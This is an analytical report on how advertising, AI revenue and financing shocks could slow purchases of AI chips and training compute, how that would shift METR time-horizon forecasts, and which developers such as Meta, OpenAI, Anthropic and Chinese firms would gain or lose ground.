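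In 2026, demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, appeared to be growing much faster than supply, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). AI Productivity's *Anthropic CEO* reported that Anthropic had planned for roughly tenfold growth in the first quarter, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the annualised rate was 80-fold, and the company could not deploy chips fast enough. But much of this demand comes from companies whose budgets depend on the same investors and the same economy. An AI revenue shock could eliminate the unmet demand within months, while a fall in advertising would leave most of it in place.

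### How long chips last and what they cost

The 15% retirement rate is open to dispute. Hyperscalers assume in their accounts that chips last five or six years. Investors such as Michael Burry argue that three or four is more realistic, according to FactSet, which favors the longer estimate for now. Rental and second-hand prices have held up for Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips, which went on sale three to six years ago. But those prices partly reflect the chip shortage, which a spending slump would ease, so they are weaker evidence of how long chips would stay useful in a downturn.

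If 30% of the stock retired each year, an average life of a little over three years, a freeze would do only slightly more damage than with the longer life. The stock would be 22% below the growing path in year 2, rather than 19%. The shorter life would matter much more if purchases were cut outright. A one-third cut would leave the stock growing 9% instead of 21%, and a cut of about half would stop its growth.

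Companies retire many chips because newer ones do the same work with less electricity, so a company that can't afford the newer ones can keep the old ones running. If it retired only 5% of its stock in the year of a one-third spending cut, the stock would grow 31%. The extra electricity would cost little compared with new chips.

Lower prices would also soften the effect of a spending cut. Hyperscalers will spend about $380 billion on computing equipment in 2026, roughly twice as much as in 2025, and FactSet attributes part of the rise to higher component prices. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips, is so scarce that it has made other kinds of memory more expensive too. These prices would probably fall if orders did. If a company cut its budget by 20% and prices fell by 10%, it would buy 11% fewer chips (0.80 ÷ 0.90 = 0.89).

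Prices would fall this way only if most buyers cut at once, as they would in an AI revenue or financing shock. A cut by Meta alone would barely lower them. Lower prices would also lead memory makers to delay new factories, so part of the loss in supply would come later, when orders recovered.

### Dividing the stock between research and users

Developers with less computing power don't necessarily train less, because they can change how they split their chips between R&D and serving users. Epoch AI's work on OpenAI's 2024 spending and 2025 capacity, and on Anthropic's 2025 costs, provides estimates for both developers in billions of dollars.

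| Developer and year | R&D compute | Serving users | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 4.0 | 1.8 | 69% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | – | – | About half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 60% |

These are estimates from press reports rather than published accounts. The serving figure for Anthropic, for example, is based on the assumption that the company's entire cost of revenue, 60 cents of each dollar, went to computing. OpenAI's move towards serving is still plausible, since its users have grown to around a billion.

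Epoch AI found that final training runs take only a minority of R&D compute at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, whose stock market filings disclose their spending. Experiments use most of the rest. A developer that loses some of its chips can therefore still do its planned final training run by running fewer experiments beforehand.

The split can also make a cut much worse for research. If R&D and serving each use half of the chips and the developer won't reduce serving, a 10% cut in the total becomes a 20% cut in R&D. In the flat-purchase example, serving would need 159 of the 257 units in year 2 to stay on its planned path. R&D would get the other 99, 38% less than planned. By year 3 it would have only 56 units, 79% less than planned and fewer than in year 1. A developer probably wouldn't let research shrink that far, but the example shows how a modest shortfall in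 total computing could stop the growth of training.

A developer short of money has good reasons to protect both serving and research. Serving brings in current revenue, and customers who get errors or long waits may leave for a competitor. Research determines whether the next model is good enough to keep them, and investors pay for the prospect of that model. Serving is easier to trim, because the developer can raise prices, tighten usage limits or give free users a smaller model. Claude's users noticed capacity problems in early 2026, so Anthropic did not completely protect them from the shortage.

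Contracts limit how far a developer can shift chips to research. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on their own servers for their own customers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that the developers may be unable to use this capacity for research.

The effect on training compute also depends on the kind of shock. If AI sales fell, serving would need fewer chips, and a developer that could still pay for the spare chips could use them for research. If investors withdrew, a company like OpenAI, whose sales cover only about half of its costs, would cut research first.

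### What a time horizon measures

To convert a loss of training compute into a delay, a forecaster needs a measure of capability that grows steadily with compute. The best known is the time horizon, published by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR gives models a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and rates each task's difficulty by how long it took people. It then fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though it may finish them in minutes. The 80% horizon is shorter because it requires a higher success rate.

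METR (2026) reports that its first dataset, from March 2025, showed the longest time horizon doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The usual figure is now a doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours and that Opus 4.6, released ten weeks later, had one of about 12 hours.

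The 12-hour estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's set had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for this uncertainty. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. If horizons double every four months, an error of that size shifts a forecast date by about five months.

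Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder than others. Fithian (2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. The tenfold jump from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the tenfold jump from 30 minutes to five hours. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises fairly evenly with each doubling, which is reassuring for forecasts that start from several hours.

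### From compute to time horizon

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive a direct link between R&D compute and the time horizon. Their model has two equations:

**Y = F(A × C)**

**yearly gain in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ**

Y is the time horizon and C is the compute used in training. A measures software progress, and it doubles if better methods let a developer train the same model with half the compute. E is the compute used for experiments. The exponent λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

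1. The horizon's growth rate equals the growth rate of C plus that of A, multiplied by a number γ. This γ is the percentage gain in the horizon from 1% more training compute.
2. Dividing the second equation by A shows that software's growth rate is proportional to E^λ / A^β. The rate stays steady only if the top and bottom of that fraction grow together, so A must grow λ/β times as fast as E. Developers have to keep adding experiments just to maintain the same pace, because ideas keep getting harder to find.
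3. If training and experiments keep constant shares of R&D compute, both grow at the same rate as the total.

Together these give

**growth of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R&D compute**

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and use 0.95 for λ/β, which gives a multiplier of about 0.89. Each doubling of R&D compute therefore produces about 0.89 doublings of the horizon. Halving compute growth would also halve horizon growth.

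Extrapolating from past to future requires γ to be constant. Whitfill and colleagues infer this from the steady growth of both the horizon and OpenAI's R&D compute until 2025. They also tested it on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within a family use nearly the same methods but very different amounts of compute, so A is fixed and only C changes. If γ is constant, plotting the logarithm of the horizon against the logarithm of compute should give a straight line with the same slope in both families.

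A single slope explained 90.6% of the variation within the families, across 30 data points and about four orders of magnitude of compute. The gains levelled off at the highest levels of compute, possibly because Meta trained all its Llama 3.1 models on the same amount of text, which wastes some of the largest model's compute. After Whitfill and colleagues adjusted for that, the slope explained 94.9% of the variation.

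This moderately supports half of the formula. The test covers only two families, and most of the horizons are estimated from other benchmarks. It also doesn't test step 2, the link between experiments and software progress, which contributes 0.95 of the 1.95 in the multiplier.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) gives a separate argument for a steady relationship. If a long task consists of many steps and the model has a small chance of failing each one, halving the error rate doubles the horizon. For example, a model has an even chance of completing 69 steps at a 1% failure rate and 138 steps at 0.5%. Errors shrink by a constant proportion each time compute doubles, so the horizon should grow by a constant proportion too.

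The size of the effect fits much less well. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that, under the standard scaling law for pre-training, halving the error takes about 90 times as much compute, whereas Whitfill's γ implies that doubling the horizon takes 4.6 times as much. Either larger models gain long-task skills faster than their prediction errors fall, or the two-family test overstates the effect of compute alone. In the second case, a compute cut would matter less than the formula predicts, but the formula would also explain past growth less well.

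### The 2033 forecast with 2026 figures

Whitfill and colleagues applied the formula to OpenAI's spending plan as *The Information* reported it in September 2025. Under that plan, compute grows at about its old pace until 2028 and then slows. They projected that AI would reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend had continued. At 80% reliability, the projected delay was seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because developers make more of the progress toward them after the slowdown begins.

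Horizons have grown faster than the paper assumed, and OpenAI now plans to spend more. It expected to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, and has commitments of about $750 billion by 2030. Spending that grew 60% a year from 2026 would reach that total. If a dollar also buys a third more computation each year, OpenAI's compute would grow about 2.1 times a year, compared with four times a year in 2024 and 2025. Compute would then double 55% as often as before, so by the formula the horizon would also double 55% as often.

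The table applies that slowdown from January 2027. It starts from Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon in February 2026 and uses a working month of 167 hours and a working year of 2,000 hours.

| Earlier doubling time | One-month tasks, no slowdown | One-month tasks, slower compute | One-year tasks, no slowdown | One-year tasks, slower compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Spring 2027 | Late summer 2027 | Summer 2028 | Late 2029 |
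| 7 months | Spring 2028 | Spring 2029 | Spring 2030 | Early 2033 |

The slowdown now delays the point when models can do one-month tasks by four to 13 months, compared with four years in the original forecast. The delay is shorter because models are much closer to that milestone and developers will have bought much of the compute for it before spending slows. One-year tasks are still delayed by 16 to 34 months. The uncertainty in the 12-hour starting point carries over to all these dates, and OpenAI may sign further contracts that make the slowdown milder.

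Unlike much real work, METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data from inside OpenAI and Google, at 80% reliability. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's, and the gap was growing. A 33-fold gap equals about five doublings, or 20 to 35 months, which is longer than the delay from most plausible spending cuts.

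### When AI does the research

The formula assumes that compute is the main limit on software progress, as Whitfill and colleagues state explicitly. This assumption is the weakest part of the forecast, because if AI systems can do the work of researchers, software could improve quickly even with no increase in the supply of chips.

The 2026 data are already hard to reconcile with the formula. Horizons went from doubling every seven months to doubling every four. OpenAI's total computing power grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, but its R&D compute grew only about threefold in 2025 because a smaller share went to R&D. So something other than a faster supply of chips raised the pace. Possible causes include research done by AI and new training methods, especially reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and a program rewards correct answers.

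The best evidence on AI research comes from Anthropic, which gave METR access to its internal data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check much of this.

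Doubling overall progress takes far more than doubling researchers' output. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's result. Progress comes from training compute as well as software, so software must have advanced two to three times as fast. Software progress in turn depends on experiments as well as researchers. If the two matter equally, researchers' work must have sped up by the square of software's speed-up, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises her estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 12 times.

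In a note four months before the report, METR (2026) guessed that speeding up researchers by about 3.5 times would double overall progress, and that this could happen in the next year or so. The gap between 3.5 and ten reflects how little anyone knows about the trade-off between researchers and chips. That trade-off also determines how much a compute cut would slow progress.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, attributes more of the acceleration to compute than METR's report does. Faster researchers have more ideas to test, so Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them more chips. Accounting for this lowers AI's share of the acceleration from the 80% in METR's report to less than half. Tadepalli infers the increase in chips from incentives rather than from a count, but Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that Anthropic's compute spending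 is growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, writes instead that labour has accelerated but compute growth has not. Figures for Anthropic's R&D compute before and after October 2025 would settle the disagreement.

Tadepalli's model gives a rough idea of how much AI labour could compensate for missing chips. It assumes the pace of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Halving R&D compute would slow software progress by 27%, and labour would have to rise 76% to offset that. If AI has multiplied researchers' work several times within a year, it could easily add another 76%.

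Training runs would still be smaller than planned, and software would have to make up for that too. If a developer had half the training compute it had planned, its software would need to be twice as efficient to produce an equally capable model. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that software efficiency multiplies by about 3.5 each year, and at that rate doubling it would take nearly seven months. At two to three times that pace, it would take two to three months.

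There are several reasons not to rely on this offset. Davidson thinks the METR report rules out the strongest version of the view that a compute shortage would block gains from extra labour, but he still finds it plausible that compute will become a bottleneck later. According to Epoch AI, much software progress may also come from changes that help only in larger training runs, so a developer that can't scale up its training runs would have fewer improvements to find. And AI models are good at only some parts of research. In tests described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports. A lab with fewer chips has to choose its experiments more carefully, which takes the same kind of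 judgement as designing a useful evaluation.

AI agents that do research use computing power that could otherwise go to training, experiments or customers. Human researchers keep working when the data centre budget falls, but as AI does more of the research, labour depends more on compute. Whitfill and colleagues show that if labour and compute grow at the same rate, the original formula holds unchanged.

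### A one-year pause and a two-year freeze

The stock equation and the horizon formula together give a delay for each spending path. In the one-year pause, additions stay flat in year 2 and then resume growing 60% a year. In the two-year freeze, they stay flat in years 2 and 3. R&D's share of the chips is constant. If the horizon depends on compute alone, it is delayed by the same number of months as the compute stock, whatever the value of γ.

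| End of year | Pause: stock against plan | Pause: months behind | Freeze: stock against plan | Freeze: months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −19% | 5 | −19% | 5 |
| 3 | −28% | 8 | −39% | 12 |
| 4 | −33% | 10 | −50% | 17 |
| 5 | −35% | 11 | −55% | 20 |

The delay keeps growing after spending recovers, because purchases resume from a lower level and never catch up. It eventually reaches 12 months for the pause and 24 months for the freeze. A burst of extra buying afterwards would shorten it. Google, Alphabet and Facebook didn't quickly make up for their missing investment after 2009 and 2020, but Meta's capex rose 40% in 2024, after its cut.

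For comparison, if Meta cut spending by 17% in year 2, its stock of AI chips would fall about two months behind plan. If spending then returned to plan, the stock would be only one month behind a year later. If uses other than R&D took half the stock and Meta cut none of them, its R&D compute would be about four months behind at first.

The estimated long-run delay is shorter when the formula includes research labour. Whitfill and colleagues give a version in which software progress depends on both labour and experiments, with labour counting for about two thirds. In this version, compute growth has a weight of 1.31 and labour growth 0.64.

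| Research labour | Delay from the pause | Delay from the freeze |
|---|---|---|
| Grows only as fast as compute | 12 months | 24 months |
| Grows 60% a year, as OpenAI's staff has | 8 months | 16 months |
| Grows tenfold a year through AI | 4 months | 7 months |

The last row extends Cotra's estimate for Anthropic into a yearly trend and assumes that AI researchers need no extra chips, so it is close to the most optimistic case. The middle row is also somewhat optimistic, because human staff growth is likely to slow in any shock that reduces compute, as it did at Meta in 2023.

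The formula also overstates the effect of short pauses because it assumes that software progress adjusts immediately to slower growth in experiments. A lab whose compute stopped growing would still have all its existing chips to experiment on. In the simplest case, with β and λ equal to 1, running a constant number of experiments raises efficiency by the same absolute amount each year, rather than by the same percentage. Software that would have become 3.5 times as efficient over the year would still become about 2.3 times as efficient.

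Because models take time to train and test, a lab that receives fewer chips in early 2028 may not release a weaker model as a result until the end of that year. The first public sign of a spending cut would probably be tighter usage limits or a smaller planned data centre, long before the cut affected benchmark results.

### Published forecasts in which funding slows

The 60% growth in the examples is already slower than in recent years and close to what analysts expected in mid-2026. In the estimates FactSet collected in July, the five hyperscalers' cash capex rises over 80% in the 2026 financial year, to about $690 billion, and then around 14% a year to more than $900 billion in 2028. If each dollar bought a third more computation every year, compute additions would grow about 50% a year. Spending has since exceeded those estimates, and Fitzgerald expects four of the companies to spend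 a trillion dollars as early as 2027.

Whitfill and colleagues also published a more pessimistic version of their forecast, in which each doubling of compute brings a smaller gain than the one before. It fits the Llama and Qwen data slightly better, with an R² of 0.972, and it delays AI's ability to do one-week tasks by seven years instead of two. Recent progress makes this version look less likely. Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of 12 hours, which would reach a 40-hour working week by September 2026 if it doubled every four months, or by February 2027 if it doubled every seven. A seven-year delay would now require progress to stop almost immediately.

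Chip production could slow the leading developers even if they had plenty of money. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025 while the world's stock tripled, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic could take a much larger share of the world's chips in the next few years. Once they use most of the world's chips, their computing power can grow only as fast as the world's stock. A funding shock at that point would hurt them more, because they could no longer compensate by renting chips from companies that needed them less.

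According to Fogelson and colleagues, continued growth depends on revenue, which has so far risen fast enough to justify the spending. Bengio and colleagues think progress to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically, and they name AI research done by AI as a possible cause of acceleration. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation of Anthropic's acceleration leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year. If progress were that fast, a cut to 2027 budgets would come too late to affect it, because the chips for those twelve months are already running or on order.

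## Which AI developers each kind of shock would help or hurt

Tighter money hurts every developer, but one that loses less than its rivals gains ground. An advertising shock would hurt Meta most and might leave more computing power for OpenAI and Anthropic to rent. An AI revenue shock would hurt OpenAI first. A financing shock would be hardest on OpenAI, small Chinese developers and SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, whose AI business, SpaceXAI, trains the Grok models.

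| Developer | Advertising shock | AI revenue shock | Financing shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Moderate loss | Moderate loss, but gains on OpenAI | Small loss |
| Meta | Large loss | Small loss, gains ground | Moderate loss |
| OpenAI | Very small loss, gains ground | Large loss | Large loss |
| Anthropic | Very small loss, gains ground | Moderate loss, later than OpenAI's | Small loss, gains ground |
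| SpaceXAI | Very small loss | Large loss | Large loss |
| ByteDance | Moderate loss if the slump reaches China | Small loss | Small loss |
| Alibaba | Small to moderate loss | Moderate loss | Small loss |
| Tencent | Small loss | Small loss | Small loss |
| Moonshot | Small loss | Large loss | Large loss |

The ratings are rough judgements of how much R&D compute each developer would lose, relative to its own plan, in the two years after a shock begins. They are comparable only within a column. A loss rated large in the advertising column is probably smaller than one rated large in the AI revenue column, because an advertising shock barely changes the expected return on AI chips.

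### The advertising shock

Meta earns 98% of its revenue from advertising, and its AI products don't yet make money that could replace lost ad revenue. Its new AI product, Muse, takes a lot of computing to run. In remarks that Fitzgerald quotes, Meta said it expected to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, which would let Muse become profitable once its revenue was large enough. Until then, heavier use of Muse would add to any shortfall. Published accounts make it close to certain that Meta is the most exposed developer. Damage to its training runs is much less certain, because Meta could borrow enough to cover a one-year gap.

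Google would lose a smaller share of its cash, and its cloud customers would keep paying unless AI sales fell too. Its own researchers could still lose computing power, because Google has contracts to supply chips and capacity to Anthropic and others. If it bought fewer chips, it might have to serve those customers before its own lab. Google's rating is therefore less certain than Meta's.

OpenAI now sells advertising as well. It began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026 and shows them mainly to free users and subscribers to its cheaper Go plan, according to 杨 (2026), in *ChatGPT 广告年化收入运行率已达 10 亿美元*. By the end of August, annualized ad revenue had reached $1 billion, from tens of thousands of advertisers, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports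 an annualized rate of $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday. Advertisers spend unusually heavily around that day, so $2 billion is the safer figure.

Even at $3 billion a year, advertising would provide only about 6% of OpenAI's annualised revenue, and the total would be less than 1% of what Google earns from advertising in a year. If OpenAI's advertising came in 15% below that rate for a year, the company would receive $450 million less, equal to 1% of the cash it expects to use in 2026. Advertising could matter more to OpenAI later, because most of ChatGPT's billion weekly users pay little or nothing. Anthropic sells no advertising and mocked OpenAI's plans in its first Super Bowl campaign. SpaceX owns the social network X, but X's ads probably bring in only a few percent of the company's revenue.

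An advertising shock would affect OpenAI and Anthropic mainly through the companies that invest in them and supply their computing. Amazon, which backs both, and Microsoft would not lose enough cash to make them abandon their contracts. Google would lose far more, but its sales of chips and computing capacity to Anthropic would bring in cash when Google needed it. OpenAI and Anthropic would probably gain ground on Meta, though confidence in this is only moderate because a recession deep enough to cause the shock could also reduce AI sales.

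### Spare capacity at Meta and SpaceX

A company short of cash can rent out some of its chips, which may directly give its rivals more computing power. In May 2026, Zuckerberg said Meta could sell capacity if it built too much, and that outside companies asked to buy some almost every week, according to TechRadar. In July, *Meta is reportedly considering a multibillion-dollar data center deal with Anthropic* (Bell, 2026) described talks that would make Meta one of the companies renting data center capacity to Anthropic. That month, Zuckerberg also confirmed that Meta was exploring a cloud business, according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg confirms Meta is eyeing an AI cloud business*.

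Meta was considering two ways to sell its AI compute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Meta reportedly plans to rent out its AI compute*. It could sell access to AI models running on its machines, including its own Muse Spark, or rent out the machines themselves. Fortune (2026) reported that Zuckerberg told analysts buyers were offering "a significant premium for what we paid for it", but he thought it would be foolish to sell all of Meta's compute. Meta also rents a lot of compute, and has agreed to pay about $48 billion to neoclouds, specialist firms such as CoreWeave that rent out AI chips.

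Leasing out computing equipment could replace only part of what Meta would lose in an advertising shock. If a year's rent is 40% of the equipment's purchase price, Meta would have to lease out $95 billion of equipment to replace the full $38 billion. That is more than all the computing equipment in its 2026 budget, assuming such equipment makes up 60% of its capex. Leasing out $20 billion of equipment would bring in $8 billion a year, about a fifth of the loss, and leave Meta most of its chips.

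SpaceX already earns a lot from leasing. Its AI segment, which includes Grok, X and capacity leased to Anthropic and Google, had revenue of $7.56 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). That was almost three times as much as in the second quarter, partly because SpaceX had bought Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for its lease, or $3.75 billion a quarter, which is about half of the segment's revenue and more than the whole company's operating income of $2.79 billion.

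Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives the contract's full value over three years, but either side can leave with 90 days' notice, so only about $3.75 billion is committed at any time. The capacity is in SpaceX's Colossus and Colossus II data centres, and SpaceX was training Grok 5 at Colossus II when it signed the deal, according to the listing document that Willison (2026) quotes. SpaceX could therefore take chips back from Anthropic for Grok within about three months. FactSet thinks it is unclear whether companies could take leased capacity back that easily, or whether tenants will stay for the full term.

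### The AI revenue shock

OpenAI would run short of money first, because its sales cover only about half of its costs. Suppose each company's sales stay at their third-quarter level for a year while its running costs double, as contracts for new computing begin. OpenAI would take in $10 billion a quarter and spend $42 billion, using $128 billion over the year, almost all of its reserves. Anthropic would take in $16.8 billion a quarter and spend $30 billion, using $53 billion over the year. At that rate, its reserves of about $250 billion would last nearly five years.

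Both companies would cut spending long before their money ran out, and some of their contracts probably allow them to delay or cancel. Even so, the test is close to OpenAI's recent experience, since its sales hardly grew between September and November. Anthropic could keep spending for longer, partly because it has spent little of the money it raised. Mowshowitz calculates that it had raised $141 billion before its listing and still held $131 billion. He also interprets its listing document as saying that Anthropic plans to automate AI research and expects to lose to rivals if it fails. A company with that plan would protect R&D compute as long as it could.

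If Anthropic, SpaceX's largest tenant, left and nobody else rented the chips, SpaceX's third-quarter operating profit would turn into a loss of about $1 billion. Grok's developers would immediately have more chips, but SpaceX would have less money to buy the next generation.

Google would lose cloud income and might be left with TPU systems it had built for sale. Unlike OpenAI, it would still have Search revenue, and its own lab could use the unsold chips. Meta has almost no AI sales to lose. Both could also buy assets that others had to sell, as cash-rich buyers did after the dot-com crash. Global Crossing, a fibre-optic network company, filed for bankruptcy in 2002 with about $22 billion of assets on its books, and the Singaporean company ST Telemedia bought 61.5% of it for $250 million.

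Buying a leading AI developer would be much harder than buying chips, unfinished data centres or small firms, which are more likely bargains. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion and Anthropic at $1.5 trillion in 2026. After an 80% fall, OpenAI would still cost about $170 billion and Anthropic $300 billion, while Meta held $90 billion in reserves in June. Competition regulators might also block a purchase by Google or Meta. Meta would gain less from lower prices than a newcomer because it has already committed to hundreds of billions of dollars of leases and purchases at boom prices.

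OpenAI's place at the bottom of this column is fairly certain. It is much less certain that Google and Meta would use the slump to buy cheaply, because the same shock would lower their own estimates of what AI can earn.

### The financing shock and the share listings

How well a company gets through a year without new debt or shares depends mainly on its reserves and on how much new money its plans need. Its credit rating also matters, because lenders usually turn away weak borrowers first. The list below ranks the main US developers and the companies that build for them from safest to most exposed. The S&P ratings are as of the end of 2025, except Oracle's.

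1. Microsoft (AAA) still had positive free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.
2. Anthropic has about $250 billion in reserves and brings in more cash than it spends.
3. Alphabet (AA+) needs outside money for its growing capex but raised $41 billion in one quarter with ease.
4. Meta (AA−) has large reserves but pays more than Microsoft to borrow.
5. Amazon (AA) has a better rating than Meta but used more cash. 王 puts its free cash flow at −$42.4 billion for the twelve months to September.
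6. OpenAI has more than $130 billion in reserves and expected to use $45 billion in 2026.
7. SpaceX spent $19.6 billion on capex in the third quarter, more than its total revenue of $14.6 billion.
8. Oracle (BBB−) has the weakest rating and plans to raise about $40 billion in the year to May 2027.

The top and bottom of this list are more certain than the middle. OpenAI and SpaceX could change places, because OpenAI's reserves would cover one bad year but probably not several, while SpaceX needs new money sooner. Gerut reports that analysts expected SpaceX's capex to rise from about $70 billion in 2026 to $197 billion in the 2028 financial year, and its debt from $51 billion in 2025 to $350 billion in 2029. SpaceX would therefore borrow about $75 billion more each year, and losing one year of that borrowing would remove more than its entire 2026 capex budget. Cash from its stock market listing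 in June would delay cuts to its capex.

Anthropic is safer than OpenAI from a financing shock, largely because it listed first. It sold shares in November 2026, and FactSet expects OpenAI to list in 2027. A shock early in 2027 would come after Anthropic had collected its money but before OpenAI had.

Anthropic's IPO also shows that investors were still willing to buy a few weeks after the October fall in AI shares. The company had expected to sell 825 million shares at $70–78 each but sold 980 million at $83, according to *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026). It raised $81 billion, a third more than it would have raised by selling the planned number of shares at the middle of the price range. Will Hobbs, chief investment officer at the wealth manager Brooks Macdonald, told Krudy that the price was too high. Strong demand for Anthropic's shares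 is weak evidence about investor demand for OpenAI, whose funding round shrank that autumn.

Anthropic (2026) announced a $26 billion private sale to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. These suppliers provided 22% of the new money, and most of them would have less to invest if AI spending fell.

If OpenAI's listing goes ahead, it could raise about $67 billion, or 18 months of cash at the 2026 rate. This assumes OpenAI raises the same share of its $852 billion valuation as Anthropic, whose two sales brought in about 8% of its $1.5 trillion value. If OpenAI's value fell by 30% first, the figure would be $47 billion.

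OpenAI is also exposed through Oracle, which builds much of its future capacity. FactSet reports that Oracle has signed leases, due to begin by its 2029 financial year, worth almost three times its capex guidance for the current year. If Oracle couldn't borrow, OpenAI's computing capacity would arrive late even if OpenAI could pay for it. Google and Amazon, Anthropic's main suppliers, are in a stronger position than Oracle.

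### Chinese developers

ByteDance, which owns TikTok, trains the Doubao models. Alibaba, an online retailer, trains Qwen, and Tencent, which runs WeChat and sells games, trains Hunyuan. Moonshot, a start-up, trains the Kimi models. The table gives the income of the three large companies, and the shares for Alibaba and Tencent are for the third quarter of 2025.

| Company | Advertising, share of revenue | Cloud, share of revenue | Capital spending |
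|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Most of it (no published accounts) | A few percent | 160 billion yuan planned for 2026 |
| Alibaba | 32%, including sales commissions | 16% | 380 billion yuan over three years from 2025 |
| Tencent | 19% | Under 30%, a figure that includes payments | 60 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2025 |

At September 2026 exchange rates, those plans and spending rates come to about $24 billion a year for ByteDance, $19 billion for Alibaba and $12 billion for Tencent. The total is about 40% of Meta's 2026 budget. The plans date from 2025, and actual 2026 spending is probably higher.

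Like Meta, ByteDance depends on advertising, and a Western recession would hurt TikTok. But ByteDance earns most of its income in China, where advertising may follow a different cycle. The two cycles are connected, since advertisers based in China supplied about 11% of Meta's revenue in 2024. Tencent is the least exposed to an advertising downturn because games and payments bring in most of its revenue. Alibaba sells the most cloud computing of the three, so an AI revenue shock would hurt it more than the others.

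State money could soften a financing shock in China. In January 2025 Bank of China, a state-owned bank, promised at least 1 trillion yuan over five years for companies in the AI supply chain, and the government set up an AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan. Such lending can continue when US bond buyers withdraw. But government priorities also change. Beijing stopped the listing of Alibaba's financial affiliate, Ant, in 2020 and fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan the next year. Alibaba also raises money abroad. In September 2025 it sold $3.2 billion of bonds that investors can convert into shares, mostly to pay for data centres.

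Like OpenAI, Moonshot depends on investors, but on a far smaller scale. At the end of 2025 it had just raised about $500 million and held more than 10 billion yuan, roughly what OpenAI uses in 12 days. Alibaba owned about 36% of Moonshot in 2024, so a fall in Alibaba's income could affect Moonshot too.

Chip supply can limit Chinese AI developers before money does, because US export rules restrict which AI chips they can buy. In November 2025 Tencent told investors that its capital spending for the year would be lower than forecast because it couldn't get enough AI chips. It had about 100 billion yuan in net cash at the time, so a moderate loss of income might not have changed how many chips it got. The same rules would stop Chinese developers from buying cheap Nvidia chips if a Western AI bust put them on the market.

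The ratings for Chinese developers are the least certain in the main table. ByteDance and Moonshot don't publish regular financial accounts, and a change in export rules could matter more than any of the three shocks.

### Whether downturns favour incumbents

An AI revenue shock would favor Google and Meta over OpenAI, because they would keep their advertising income while OpenAI lost sales. This fits the usual expectation that companies with established profits gain from downturns because weaker rivals run out of money. A financing shock fits it less well, because Anthropic now has nearly three times Meta's reserves. In an advertising shock, the established companies' profits would fall.

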